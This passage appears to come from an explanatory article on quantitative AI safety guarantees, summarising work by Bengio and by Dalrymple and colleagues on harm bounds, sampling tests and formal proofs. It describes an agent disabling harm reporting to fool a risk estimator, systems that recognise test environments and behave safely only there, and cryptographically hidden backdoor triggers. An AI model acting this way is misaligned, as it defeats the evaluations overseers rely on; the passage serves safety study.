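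The guarantee can make the system extremely cautious. With 1,000 equally likely theories and δ = 10⁻⁶, α must be below one in a billion, so even a theory with a probability of one in a billion can block an action. If one theory predicts a failure in one use out of 100,000 and its only remaining rival predicts none, excluding the first theory takes about 2.1 million real uses without a failure. More simulation can't replace these observations, because simulating a theory doesn't test whether it is correct.

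Bengio and colleagues tested the method on an agent that repeatedly chose among ten actions and died if its reward was too high. There were 1,024 possible reward rules, all equally likely at first, so the guarantee applies only if α is below 1/1,024. When α was very small, the agent rarely died, but the method rejected nearly every action. When α was close to 1, the method seldom intervened and the agent died often. Intermediate values gave results similar to averaging the harm probability over all theories.

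The bound depends on the true theory being on the list. If it is missing, the evidence may favour theories that predict ordinary events well but underestimate a rare harm. The method can also confuse harm with reports of harm. As long as the reporting works, the theory "this action causes harm" and the theory "this action causes a report of harm" make the same predictions. If an agent disables the reporting, the observations favour the second theory, which then predicts no harm. Bengio and colleagues describe stopping an agent from learning to exploit mistakes in the system that estimates the risk as an open problem.

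### Systems that recognise a test

Sampling assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. A system that recognises simulations and behaves safely in them can pass any number of runs and still fail in one real use out of a hundred. Reducing δ doesn't help, because the runs are evidence only about how the system behaves in simulations. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that testing can't easily rule out the possibility that a system detects features found only in test environments and uses them to subvert the evaluation.

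A hidden trigger causes a similar problem. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that someone could build one into a model in a way that is cryptographically hard to detect. If the trigger is a particular sequence of 128 random bits, a random input contains it with probability about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. A sampled bound of one in a million can be correct for random inputs even though an attacker who knows the trigger can cause a failure every time.

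A formal proof of safety applies to every input that the world model allows, whether or not the system takes that input for a test. If any of those inputs triggers harmful behaviour, no valid proof of the system's safety exists. But the system may respond to something that the world model leaves out, such as the date or the behaviour of a particular network connection. A proof can then be valid for the model and still miss a failure that this causes.
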